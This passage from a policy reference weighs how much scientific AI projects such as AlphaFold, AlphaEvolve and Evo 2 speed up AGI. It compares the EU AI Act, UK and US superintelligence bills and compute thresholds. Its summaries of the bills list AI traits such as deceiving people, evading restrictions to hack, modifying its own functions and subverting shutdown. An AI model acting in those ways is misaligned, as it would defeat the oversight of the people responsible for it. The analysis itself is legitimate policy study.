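| Ban searches through large spaces of possible algorithms | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |
| Require developers to declare one specific task | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |

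All four rules classify AlphaFold as narrow and AlphaEvolve as work that speeds up general AI. They also classify AlphaChip as narrow, because they are based on a system's methods and range, but AlphaChip contributes to general AI through the chips it helps to design. An assessor can find such cases only by separately checking each way a project could contribute to general AI.

### Eight verdicts

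The verdicts below are this reference's own judgement, meant for readers who think it would be bad to reach AGI sooner. "Leave alone" means that such a reader has no good reason to oppose the project on those grounds. "Danger" covers harm from misuse or error, apart from any effect on AGI.

| Project | Range | Spillover | Good | Danger | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Narrow | Low | High | Low | Leave alone | High |
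| AI weather model | Narrow | Very low | High | Very low | Leave alone | High |
| AI mammography | Narrow | Very low | Medium | Low | Leave alone | High |
| Evo 2 | Narrow | Low | Medium | Possibly high | Leave alone as AI research, but scrutinise for misuse | Medium |
| AlphaProof | Narrow | Medium | Low so far | Low | Borderline | Low |
| AlphaEvolve | General | High | Medium | Medium | Oppose its use on AI development | Medium |
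| AlphaChip | Narrow | Medium | Low | Low | Oppose its use on AI chips | Low |
| AI co-scientist | General | Medium | Medium, possibly high | Medium | Borderline | Low |

**AlphaFold** has changed which proteins biologists study, but no leading general model is known to use the techniques invented for it. A new version would probably bring AGI only a day or two closer, like the protein predictor in the earlier worked example. The verdict would change if a leading general model turned out to depend on something the AlphaFold team invented.

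An **AI weather model** outputs grids of wind, temperature and other measurements, which are of little use to a chatbot, and earlier hurricane warnings are hard to misuse. The most likely mistake is to overlook other uses for its methods. Some developers want general models that predict how physical scenes will unfold, and the verdict would change if weather forecasting techniques made those models much better.

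**AI mammography** applies well-known image-recognition methods to one kind of scan. The main doubt is medical, because some of the extra cancers it finds might never have caused harm. If longer follow-up showed that most of them were harmless, the program would be much less valuable, but it still wouldn't be a step towards AGI. It would become one only if a method developed for the scans spread to general models.

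**Evo 2** handles many tasks in genetics and none outside it. Its developers trained it much as others train language models, and its design lets it process up to a million letters of DNA at once. Developers of general models also want to process long inputs efficiently, so this design is the most plausible way for the work to spill over into general AI. If the developers of a leading language model adopted it with good results, Evo 2 would become a borderline case. Its danger rating depends instead on how much it would help someone design a harmful virus after further training on viral DNA.

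**AlphaProof** can write only Lean proofs, but another company could train a general model on the same automatically checked problems. The spillover rating stays at medium because general models overtook AlphaProof within a year and many companies already train on checkable problems, so they would probably have made most of the same progress anyway. Researchers could settle the matter by training two copies of a general model, only one of them on Lean proofs, and comparing them on programming and science. Opposing AlphaProof would be justified if the copy trained on Lean proofs did clearly better, but if it did no better, AlphaProof would belong in the same category as AlphaFold.

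The verdict on **AlphaEvolve** depends on who uses it. A chemist who uses it to speed up a simulation contributes little to general AI beyond the fee for access, while Google's engineers use it to make Gemini cheaper to train. The known savings are small, since a 1% cut in training time is worth a few days of progress at most. The larger worry is that an agent able to rewrite a kernel can also search for better training methods. If several more years of use produced only savings of this size, opposing AlphaEvolve would be hard to justify.

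**AlphaChip** is as narrow as a chess program, but better layouts for AI chips mostly benefit AI. Confidence that it speeds up AGI should be low because other chip designers doubt that it beats commercial software. If an independent comparison on Google's own chips proved them right, AlphaChip would contribute almost nothing to AGI, and opponents of AGI would have no reason to oppose it.

**AI co-scientist** runs on Gemini, so it is fairest to judge the project by what it adds to Gemini. It adds customers, prestige and a method for organising agents to propose and criticise hypotheses, which a company could also use for AI research. The system could also help someone with a dangerous biological project. The verdict would shift towards leaving it alone if a drug reached patients because of the system, and towards opposition if there were evidence that AI developers rely on it to choose their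 experiments.

### When the criteria conflict

AI co-scientist may combine great benefits with substantial spillover, and so may some tools meant to protect people from AI. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends speeding up AI that automates safety research, though it concedes that a deliberate effort may bring an application forward by only a few weeks or months. Even that could matter if people got a protective ability before the dangerous ability it guards against. But an agent that can run safety experiments can probably also run experiments that make models more capable, so the same effort may bring the danger forward too.

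In such cases, Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends weighing the benefit of having the application earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if nobody pursued it and AGI arrived later as a result. Many applications don't need such a careful comparison. A negotiation tool, for example, might bring AGI closer by attracting investment to AI and delay it by drawing talented people away from other AI work, but both effects are probably tiny.

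The balance can also shift over time. Forethought expects the world to lose more by forgoing applications as AI does more of its important work. Someone who opposes AI co-scientist today could reasonably support it in three years, even if they are just as afraid of AGI.

Evo 2 presents the opposite conflict, since it has little spillover but may be very dangerous. Someone worried about epidemics may have a strong reason to object to it, even though someone who fears only AGI has none. An opponent of AGI research wants certain work to stop, while someone worried about epidemics may be satisfied if developers leave out viral data, test the model for misuse and control who can download it. Combining both concerns in one score would make it harder to see which remedy fits.

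### Three ways to combine the criteria

Comparing many projects nevertheless requires some rule for combining benefit and spillover. Three simple ones are:

- **Weighted sum**: subtract a fixed penalty from the project's net benefit for every day by which it brings AGI closer.
- **Veto**: reject any project that brings AGI closer by more than a set number of days, whatever its benefit.
- **Ratio**: divide the net benefit by the number of days.

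The invented figures in this table show how much the choice matters. Net benefit is in points, after subtracting any harm from misuse. The weighted sum subtracts one point per day, and the veto applies above five days. The figures for AlphaEvolve cover all its uses.

| Project | Net benefit | Days closer | Weighted sum | Veto | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | 60 | 1.5 | 58.5 | Accepted | 40 |
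| AlphaEvolve | 40 | 20 | 20 | Rejected | 2 |
| AI mammography | 15 | 0.1 | 14.9 | Accepted | 150 |

AlphaEvolve ranks second by weighted sum but last by ratio, and the veto rules it out. If the penalty were two points a day, its weighted sum would be zero, and mammography would rank above it on that measure too.

The weighted sum and the ratio always agree on whether a project is worth having at a given penalty, and disagree only about which project is best. If B is the benefit, S the number of days and w the penalty per day, then B − wS is positive exactly when B/S is greater than w. Mammography has the highest ratio because it does some good and its number of days is close to zero, while AlphaFold has the highest weighted sum because it does more good in total.

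A foundation choosing a few projects to fund should normally use the weighted sum. The ratio is better when there is a limit on the total speed-up, for instance if governments agreed that all scientific AI together could bring AGI no more than 30 days closer. Approving projects from the highest ratio down would then yield close to the greatest total benefit. But the ratio becomes unreliable when S is near zero, because halving a tiny estimate of S doubles the ratio. It is meaningless when S is negative, as S would be for a project that mainly drew engineers away from Gemini.

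A veto needs the least information, since nobody has to measure benefits or agree on a penalty. This makes it attractive for a treaty between governments that don't trust each other, and Scher and colleagues' test for specific applications is a veto. Its weakness is the sharp cutoff. A five-day limit rejects a project that would cure malaria but bring AGI six days closer, and accepts twenty trivial projects that would each bring it four days closer, or 80 days in all.

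In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) recommend judging safety research by its ratio of safety to general capabilities, and suggest that more cautious researchers apply something close to a veto. Their example is anomaly detection, or noticing inputs unlike those a model has seen before. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at this, so they ask researchers to measure both safety and general capabilities, and to show that safety has improved by more than the extra capability would explain. Science projects could copy the method by reporting scores on general tasks alongside scores in their own field.

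### How likely spillover must be before opposition pays

All these rules depend on estimates that may be wrong. An opponent of AGI can mistakenly oppose a harmless project or leave alone one that materially speeds up AGI. Let p be the chance that the project speeds up AGI materially, say by a month. Let H be the harm that opposition prevents if the project does speed up AGI materially, and C the harm that opposition causes if it doesn't. For now, assume that opposition always stops the project.

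On average, opposition then gains pH and loses (1 − p)C. It pays when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C/(C + H)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If failing to oppose a dangerous project is nine times as bad as wrongly opposing a harmless one, the threshold is 10%.

Suppose the project is a medical research assistant, and stopping it would cost 20,000 lives because treatments would arrive later. C is then 20,000. To find H, one has to know how many lives an extra month before AGI would save. Two people might both think that ten more years of preparation would halve the chance of AI killing everyone, with each month helping equally, but disagree about how large that chance is:

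| | Higher estimate of risk | Lower estimate of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI kills everyone | 10% | 0.1% |
| Fall in that chance from one month's delay | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 240,000 |
| Lives saved on average, out of 8 billion | 3.3 million | 33,000 |
| H, after subtracting the 20,000 lives lost with the project | 3.3 million | 13,000 |
| Threshold for p | 0.6% | 60% |

If the assistant has a 5% chance of bringing AGI a month closer, the first person should oppose it and the second shouldn't, even if they agree on every fact about it. Neither estimate has to be unusual. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperforms people at every task, so most respondents gave a lower figure.

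The overall risk matters less than how much a delay would reduce it. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 85% likely but that preparation would not help at all gets an H of zero or less, and has no reason to oppose anything on these grounds. Someone who counts the future generations that extinction would prevent gets a far larger H and a threshold close to zero.

The calculation should also include the expected benefits of AGI. If AGI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, a month's delay would lead to about 500,000 more deaths. Subtracting these deaths from H raises the first person's threshold only from 0.6% to 0.7%. The second person's H becomes negative, so opposing the project does harm even if it is certain to speed up AGI. Barnett and others who expect large benefits and little danger are in this position.

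The two mistakes also differ in how easily people can correct them. Campaigners can stop opposing a harmless project once they learn more, though patients may have died in the meantime. But nobody can take back a training method once it has been published. This is a reason to act earlier against methods about to be published than against services a company could still withdraw.

Taken literally, a threshold of 0.6% would have the first person opposing a large part of applied science. But opposition often fails, and it uses effort that could have gone elsewhere. If q is the chance that a campaign stops the project and k is the value of the best alternative use of the same effort, opposition pays when

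p > (C + k/q)/(C + H)

Suppose a campaign has a 1% chance of success, and the first person could instead campaign against a project with the same C and H but a 30% chance of speeding up AGI. That alternative would save about 9,800 lives on average, so k/q is 980,000. This raises the threshold from 0.6% to 30%. The medical assistant, at 5%, would be worth stopping if doing so took no effort, but not worth a campaign.

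## How laws and bills draw the line

Campaigners can judge projects one at a time, but legislators have to write a rule in advance that judges can apply to projects nobody has thought of yet. A statute can't forbid projects that bring AGI more than five days closer, because no court could measure that. Laws therefore rely on things an inspector can check, such as what a system can do, what it outputs, how much computation its training took, or what research its makers are doing.

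Four texts illustrate the options. The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models without banning them. The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill and the US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, both introduced in September 2026, would ban the most capable systems and some steps towards them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, would do the same internationally. This is how each text would probably treat a protein predictor and an agent that searches for better algorithms:

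| Text | Main test | AlphaFold | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Competence at a wide range of tasks | Not general-purpose | Legal, with duties for the maker of the Gemini models it runs on |
| UK bill | Dangerous skills, or AI research that AI carries out with little human direction | Allowed | Allowed for chemistry, possibly banned for AI research |
| US bill | Exceeding people in most domains, or having one of six precursor traits | Probably allowed | Probably banned for every use |
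| Draft treaty | Large training runs, and research that advances general capabilities | Allowed | Banned where it makes general models much better or cheaper |

Mistakes have far more serious consequences under some of these texts than others. A company that the EU wrongly counts as the maker of a general-purpose model has to write extra documentation, whereas an offence under the UK bill could lead to life in prison. A vague boundary is therefore much easier to tolerate in the European law.

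### The EU's test for a general-purpose model

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, however its maker sells it. The definition also requires that other companies be able to build the model into their own products. Makers of such models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The definition leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. The Act as a whole exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research.

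"Significant generality" is vague in the way that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticize. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines offer a more practical test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It considers image and video generators more limited but still flexible enough to include, so DALL-E 3 would probably count.

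Both parts of the test are only indicators. A model that passes both isn't general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and an unusually versatile model that fails one may still be general-purpose. The Commission's examples of narrow models include one that only transcribes speech into text and one that models the weather, each trained with ten times the threshold.

AlphaFold fails both parts, since it outputs atomic positions rather than language and its training took far fewer than 10²³ operations. Evo 2's training took well over 10²³ operations, but it outputs DNA, so it would normally be excluded too. These results are consistent with the test of trying a model on several unrelated fields, and they don't depend on whether flexibility within biology makes a model general.

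Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose language model, for example to build a chemistry model, normally becomes responsible for a new model only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computation used for the original. Most specialist fine-tuning takes far less. Wang and colleagues would still call the result general-purpose, but the company wouldn't have the full duties of a model maker.

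The Act has no category for a project's contribution to general AI. Google's duties as the maker of Gemini are the same whether AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to speed up chemistry or the training of the next Gemini. A new training method published as a paper is neither a model nor a system, so the Act doesn't cover it. This is reasonable for a product safety law, but opponents of AGI can borrow only its test of whether a model can do a wide range of tasks. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI, did not change the definition of a general-purpose model.

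### Precursors in the UK bill

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, drafted the UK bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, which very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government won't support the bill but is exploring narrower measures. The definition of superintelligence that Pinsent Masons quotes matches ControlAI's published draft, except that it has "capability" instead of "capabilities".

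ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by danger rather than intelligence. The term covers any AI system that could seriously damage the country's security because it can defeat, evade or undermine the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The system needn't be general, so a program that could only hack might qualify if it could shut down every military and police network. The definition excludes a system that outdid every scientist but posed no threat to the state.

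Waiting until a system can defeat the army would be too late, so most of the draft deals with three kinds of precursor:

- **Resources** are measurable inputs that are essential to building superintelligence. The government would have to list compute, meaning the capacity of chips designed mainly for AI. Designated suppliers would record who receives it, how much they receive and, if known, what for.
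- **Skills** are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The four on the list are breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. A skill counts only if the system can exercise it without meaningful human direction.
- **Accelerants** are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The draft names one, automated AI research and development, and ministers could add others with Parliament's approval.

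The draft would require monitoring of resources and precautions against improving the skills, and it would ban work on accelerants. People who intentionally pursue an accelerant could go to prison for life, the same maximum as for building superintelligence. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

AlphaFold is far from meeting any of these precursors. Even if somebody used its predictions to design a toxin, AlphaFold wouldn't have developed a weapon without human direction. The same is true of Evo 2. Addressing human misuse of biological models would require a different law.

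AlphaEvolve is a harder case. The draft counts optimising the components of AI systems as automated AI research, so it covers making a faster kernel for Gemini if the AI acts with "material autonomy". This requires that the AI determine or strongly influence the objectives, designs or methods, and that no person has specified or approved these before each material stage. Google's engineers choose the problem and write the program that scores the answers, but AlphaEvolve then tries many versions of the code that nobody has seen. The draft doesn't define a stage. Google would be committing an offence if every round of changes is a material stage, but probably not if the whole search is one stage.

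The passage on automated research also doesn't require the approval to be thoughtful. For the precursor skills, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but this passage has no such wording. A company might therefore avoid the ban by paying someone to approve each step without reading it. In the same passage, the subsection defining material autonomy refers to itself, evidently by mistake for the one before it.

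The draft does have two advantages over a test of range. Its description of automated research includes designing AI chips, so it at least raises the question of whether AlphaChip's work is acceptable, however narrow the program is. And because an accelerant is a goal rather than a system, a chemist could keep using AlphaEvolve for molecular simulations even if Google had to stop using it on Gemini, which is close to the previous section's conclusion about AlphaEvolve.

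### Transferable gains and research for other purposes

Section 13(4)(c) is the clause closest to the spillover criterion. It would require developers to identify and manage abilities that aren't precursor skills but are likely to produce "transferable gains" in one, because both depend on the same techniques, knowledge or underlying competence.

Huan and colleagues found that training a model on mathematics can also improve its programming. Better programming probably helps a model break into computers. A university group that repeated the experiment might therefore have to check whether its model had become better at hacking, whereas AlphaFold's developers would have almost nothing to check.

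The clause covers less than the spillover criterion. It applies to four dangerous skills rather than general capabilities, and only to what a developer's own systems learn, not to what other companies later do with a published method. The first transformer would have passed because it could translate sentences but could not hack computer systems.

Under the draft, an improvement would be "material" if a competent evaluator would see a meaningful increase in the skill. The government could set numerical thresholds, but these would be evidence, not proof. The Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament why the precautions go no further than the threats require, and review that explanation at least every six months. The burden on each developer would have to be proportionate to the risk. These safeguards would give a protein laboratory some protection against an overcautious regulator.

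Section 7(3) has the opposite aim, to stop developers from hiding behind good causes. A person accused of intentionally working towards superintelligence couldn't use any of these as a defence:

- The work was meant to bring benefits.
- It followed a voluntary safety code.
- It was "an adjunct to research for other purposes".

Without the last of these, a company could describe automated AI research as a stage in curing cancer.

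Prosecutors would have to prove that somebody designed the work to develop or facilitate superintelligence, so the clause doesn't outlaw cancer research. But facilitating includes any work designed to materially improve a precursor skill. A security company might train an agent to break into its clients' networks by itself, so that they can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. The company would be deliberately improving a listed skill, and its good purpose would be no defence. The draft puts narrow work of this kind at much greater legal risk than protein prediction.

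A separate offence covers recklessness about the risk of developing superintelligence. The draft presumes a substantial risk if a person's work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, but a conviction also requires that they were less careful than a reasonable person with the same expertise would have been. Developers have a defence if they didn't intend to contribute to an offence, couldn't reasonably have known that they might, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A protein researcher could show this easily, but it would be harder for researchers who train language models on mathematics, now that others have published evidence of its side effects.

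### How the US bill defines superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who sponsor the US bill, changed their definition of superintelligence in September 2026. On 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* described a system that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. When they introduced the bill on 23 September, their press release, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

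The earlier wording would cover many general-purpose models already on sale, since they match people at a broad range of tasks. The later wording is narrower, but still closer to common definitions of AGI than to superintelligence, which usually means AI far beyond the best humans. Whether a model is covered depends largely on which people it is compared with. The best current models may well exceed an average adult in most domains, but not the leading expert in each. Morris and colleagues dealt with this problem by specifying a percentile of skilled adults. Neither wording would cover AlphaFold, because it exceeds people in only one domain.

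The bill has a second test, which is more likely to affect current systems. According to the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Nobody would be allowed to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one, including inside a company. Reason's article and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe five:

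- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving people
- modifying its own functions

The sixth may be subverting shutdown commands, which *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, mentions among the dangerous abilities to be banned.

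AlphaFold has none of these traits in its ordinary use, but Evo 2 is less clearly exempt. Although the gap in its training data might keep it legal, a version trained further on human viruses could count as helping to design biological weapons. There may be good reasons to ban such a version, but it would not be a step towards superintelligence, since it would still do nothing outside genetics. The trait of modifying its own functions could cover systems even further from AGI. For example, a spam filter that keeps learning from new messages changes how it works every day, so a court would need a much tighter definition than the phrase provides.

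AlphaEvolve automates part of AI research, so the bill would probably ban it. The ban would apply to possessing the system, whatever its owner does with it. Both the engineers who work on Gemini and the chemists who use AlphaEvolve to speed up their simulations would therefore lose access to it.

### Whether the US bill would outlaw current models

Reason argues that the bill would make today's leading models illegal. It relies on the sponsors' own press release, which says that AI models can already hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursor traits, and one is enough for a ban. Reason accepts that it is debatable whether the doubling of progress that METR measured at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research. But the bill also covers systems that "automate" research, without a qualifier like "greatly".

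A defender of the bill could answer that automating "the process" of AI research means doing all of it. By METR's account, current models can't yet do that, so they might not have this trait. But the sponsors' press release makes that reading hard to maintain, and the models would also have to lack the other traits to fall outside the bill. Reason's conclusion is probably right for the most capable general-purpose models.

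Casar had told reporters in September that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, and spoke with enthusiasm about possible medical breakthroughs, Roll Call reported. He said this before Reason's article appeared, and it doesn't answer the objection, which is to the ban on precursor traits, not the pause. A better answer is that the bill is meant to outlaw some current abilities. Casar promised in the press release that it would "immediately halt" AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. The proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model by removing the trait. Nobody has shown how to remove a general model's skill at AI research without damaging its ability to program.

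Readers who want a pause may therefore accept everything Reason says about general models and still support the bill, but they have more reason to worry about its effect on specialised tools. Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at 20 years in prison. With penalties like that, a cautious laboratory might abandon a legal project because it couldn't tell whether the bill banned it.

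### Bans on self-improvement alone

In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract some Republican support. Such a ban would not cover Evo 2 or most other scientific software, but it would need to define recursive self-improvement. Reason notes that the September bill mentions the term once and never defines it.

Representative Ro Khanna plans to introduce a bill that would at least temporarily ban AI that can improve itself and change its objectives without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. Casar described recursive self-improvement in similar terms when he introduced the September bill, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

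A ban that covers only improvement without human input may miss most of what is speeding up AI now. People set AlphaEvolve's goals, and researchers at Anthropic still direct the work that AI makes faster. Such a ban could prevent a more dangerous stage later, but it would do very little for opponents of AGI who want slower progress today. If the words "without human input" were removed, the ban could cover any programmer who uses an AI assistant to write training code. The UK draft's "material autonomy" is meant to fall between these two versions, so its loose wording matters a lot.

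### The draft treaty's combination of limits

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines the research rules described in the previous section with limits on computation. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

The research rules would catch a published training method, which the EU's test misses. They also come closer than either bill to what opponents of AGI care about, because they depend on whether the work advances general abilities. But that is harder for an inspector to check than the number of chips. Someone would have to judge, perhaps before an experiment begins, whether its results will transfer to general models. As the earlier estimates of spillover showed, such judgements are unreliable in close cases.

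The limit on training runs has the opposite fault. It is easy to check but takes no account of what the model does. Evo 2 shows how much this matters. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each unit of data. Evo 2's largest version has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA:

6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

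That is more than twice the proposed limit and about seven times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3, a general language model, in 2020. Without an exemption, the treaty would forbid training Evo 2 again but allow training GPT-3 again under monitoring.

### What compute thresholds can still separate

Many small scientific models are easy to separate from leading general ones by training computation alone. Training AlphaFold 2 took about 11 days on 128 TPU cores, which couldn't have performed 10²² operations in that time even at full speed. Training GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 newer TPUs, or at most about 2 × 10²² operations. A threshold of 10²³ operations excludes both without anyone having to decide whether they are narrow.

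High compute thresholds are meant to pick out the most capable models, but they no longer do so reliably. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, so they would be exempt if California counts operations the same way.

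A lower threshold of 10²⁵ training operations still works for now, because AlphaFold, GraphCast and Evo 2 are all below it and a general model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is above it. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses systemic risk, and its maker then has to test for serious dangers and reduce them. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the same figure would trigger the pause in the US bill.

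Better algorithms will also make this figure less useful over time. The table shows how long it would take until developers could train a model at each threshold that is as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today, assuming the threefold and sixfold yearly savings in computation mentioned earlier.

| Threshold | Where it appears | At threefold a year | At sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
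| 10²⁵ | EU systemic risk; reported US pause | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 10²⁴ | Draft treaty's limit on training | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 10²³ | EU test for general-purpose models | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

Leading models that took fewer than 10²⁶ operations would reach that point sooner. Both rates are uncertain. The main argument for the treaty's combination of limits is that a successful ban on research would slow both rates.

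Lowering the threshold every year would keep up with better algorithms but bring in more scientific models. A threshold of 10²⁴ operations already includes Evo 2. The EU's test for general-purpose models avoids this by also considering the type of output, which will matter more as capable language models need less computation. Governments can also set different thresholds for different dangers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have been far above that lower threshold. Under the order, the government could treat a biological model as a possible biological danger without implying that it was a step towards AGI.

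No threshold on training compute can deal with AlphaEvolve or AlphaChip. AlphaEvolve runs on a model that Google has already trained, so a new use of it adds no training compute, and AlphaChip is too small to reach any threshold in the table. Developers can also get more from an existing model by using more compute to run it. The UK draft's registers of chip supply would record some of this use, because they cover computing capacity for any purpose. But they could show only that a company has many chips, not whether it is using them to design drugs or to improve its next model.

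The most workable law for someone who wants to stop short of AGI would therefore use computation only to decide which models to examine. Models below about 10²³ operations would not need to be examined as possible general-purpose AI. Above that level, developers would have to show that a model's range is narrow, as it is for the speech transcriber and the weather model. A separate rule, with no minimum computation, would cover the use of AI to improve general models or design their chips. It would have to apply to that use rather than to the program itself, so that chemists could still use AlphaEvolve.

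## Which work to criticise

Neither the UK nor the US bill has become law, so opponents of AGI still have to rely mainly on public pressure, and they disagree about where to apply it. Most of them, and most of their opponents, take one of four positions:

- Oppose general-purpose AI and openly praise narrow science.
- Judge companies as a whole, whatever their individual projects do.
- Exempt nothing, because even narrow successes bring money and prestige to the developers of AGI.
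- Don't campaign against research at all.

### Praising narrow science

Karl von Wendt and Anthony Aguirre both oppose the race to AGI while recommending specialised tools for scientists. If a project does a lot of good and barely speeds up AGI, attacking it wastes effort and makes critics look hostile to science.

Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, the group that drafted the UK bill, offers a similar reassurance in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026). He insists that the ban "is not about AI in general" and calls AI vital for defence, science and economic competitiveness. He wants to prohibit only superintelligence, by which he means swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control.

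Miotti's exemption covers far more than narrow science. Under it, companies could keep selling general-purpose models and, within limits, improving them. Someone who objects to all research on general capabilities would find this too lenient. However, ControlAI's draft would also ban automated AI research.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, has a similarly limited target. As quoted in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely. The demand doesn't mention current AI or scientific research, so people who disagree about both could sign it. The signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security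 adviser. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reported over 50,000 signatures soon after publication.

### Judging companies

The Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* in November 2026. The statement calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. The statement says it singles out Anthropic because, although rivals are in the same race, only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company.

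Some of the charges are easier to check than others. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that in February Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development on its own if safety measures were inadequate. Its filing with the US financial regulator also described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The Center for AI Safety also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York. This is harder to judge, because a company may sincerely think the changes it asks for would improve a bill. Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment for *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that the statement is an accusation about the company's conduct, not a technical test of its models.

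Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that the signatories rarely agree on anything about AI. Miotti and Aguirre signed, but so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants people to build AI as fast as possible. Verdon can hardly share Miotti's reasons. They could sign the same text because it concerns honesty and power and doesn't ask Anthropic to stop any particular line of research. So the breadth of the coalition isn't evidence that its members agree about which work is dangerous.

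Judging a whole company makes sense when the decision is about the whole company, as it is for investors, who can't buy a share in one project. Sorting the projects would help them only as a step towards judging the company. The statement came out the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, and one signatory, the physicist Max Tegmark, urged people to think twice before investing. The share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to Mint, though nobody knows what it would have raised without the statement.

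Published grades are another way to judge companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let customers download models and add their own safety controls. The index is also of limited use to opponents of AGI because it grades how carefully companies manage risks, not how much they advance general AI. The company with the best grade could also be the one doing the most to bring AGI closer.

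Some critics think a careful company does more harm than a careless one. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried but argues that their decision to build AI anyway makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build it. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, replied that Anthropic is well placed to work on the safety problem, though he thought it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence. Their dispute depends on whether other companies would have slowed down if Anthropic had stayed out, which neither of them can show.

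### Exempting nothing

Few prominent groups argue for criticising all AI research, but people on AI safety forums sometimes come close. One contributor urges readers to discuss nearly every idea about AI only in private, among trusted safety researchers, because far more people are trying to build superintelligence than to make it safe. Another points out that most AI researchers work on many separate problems rather than on AGI. If every company aiming at AGI stopped tomorrow, the rest of the field would continue and might reach AGI anyway.

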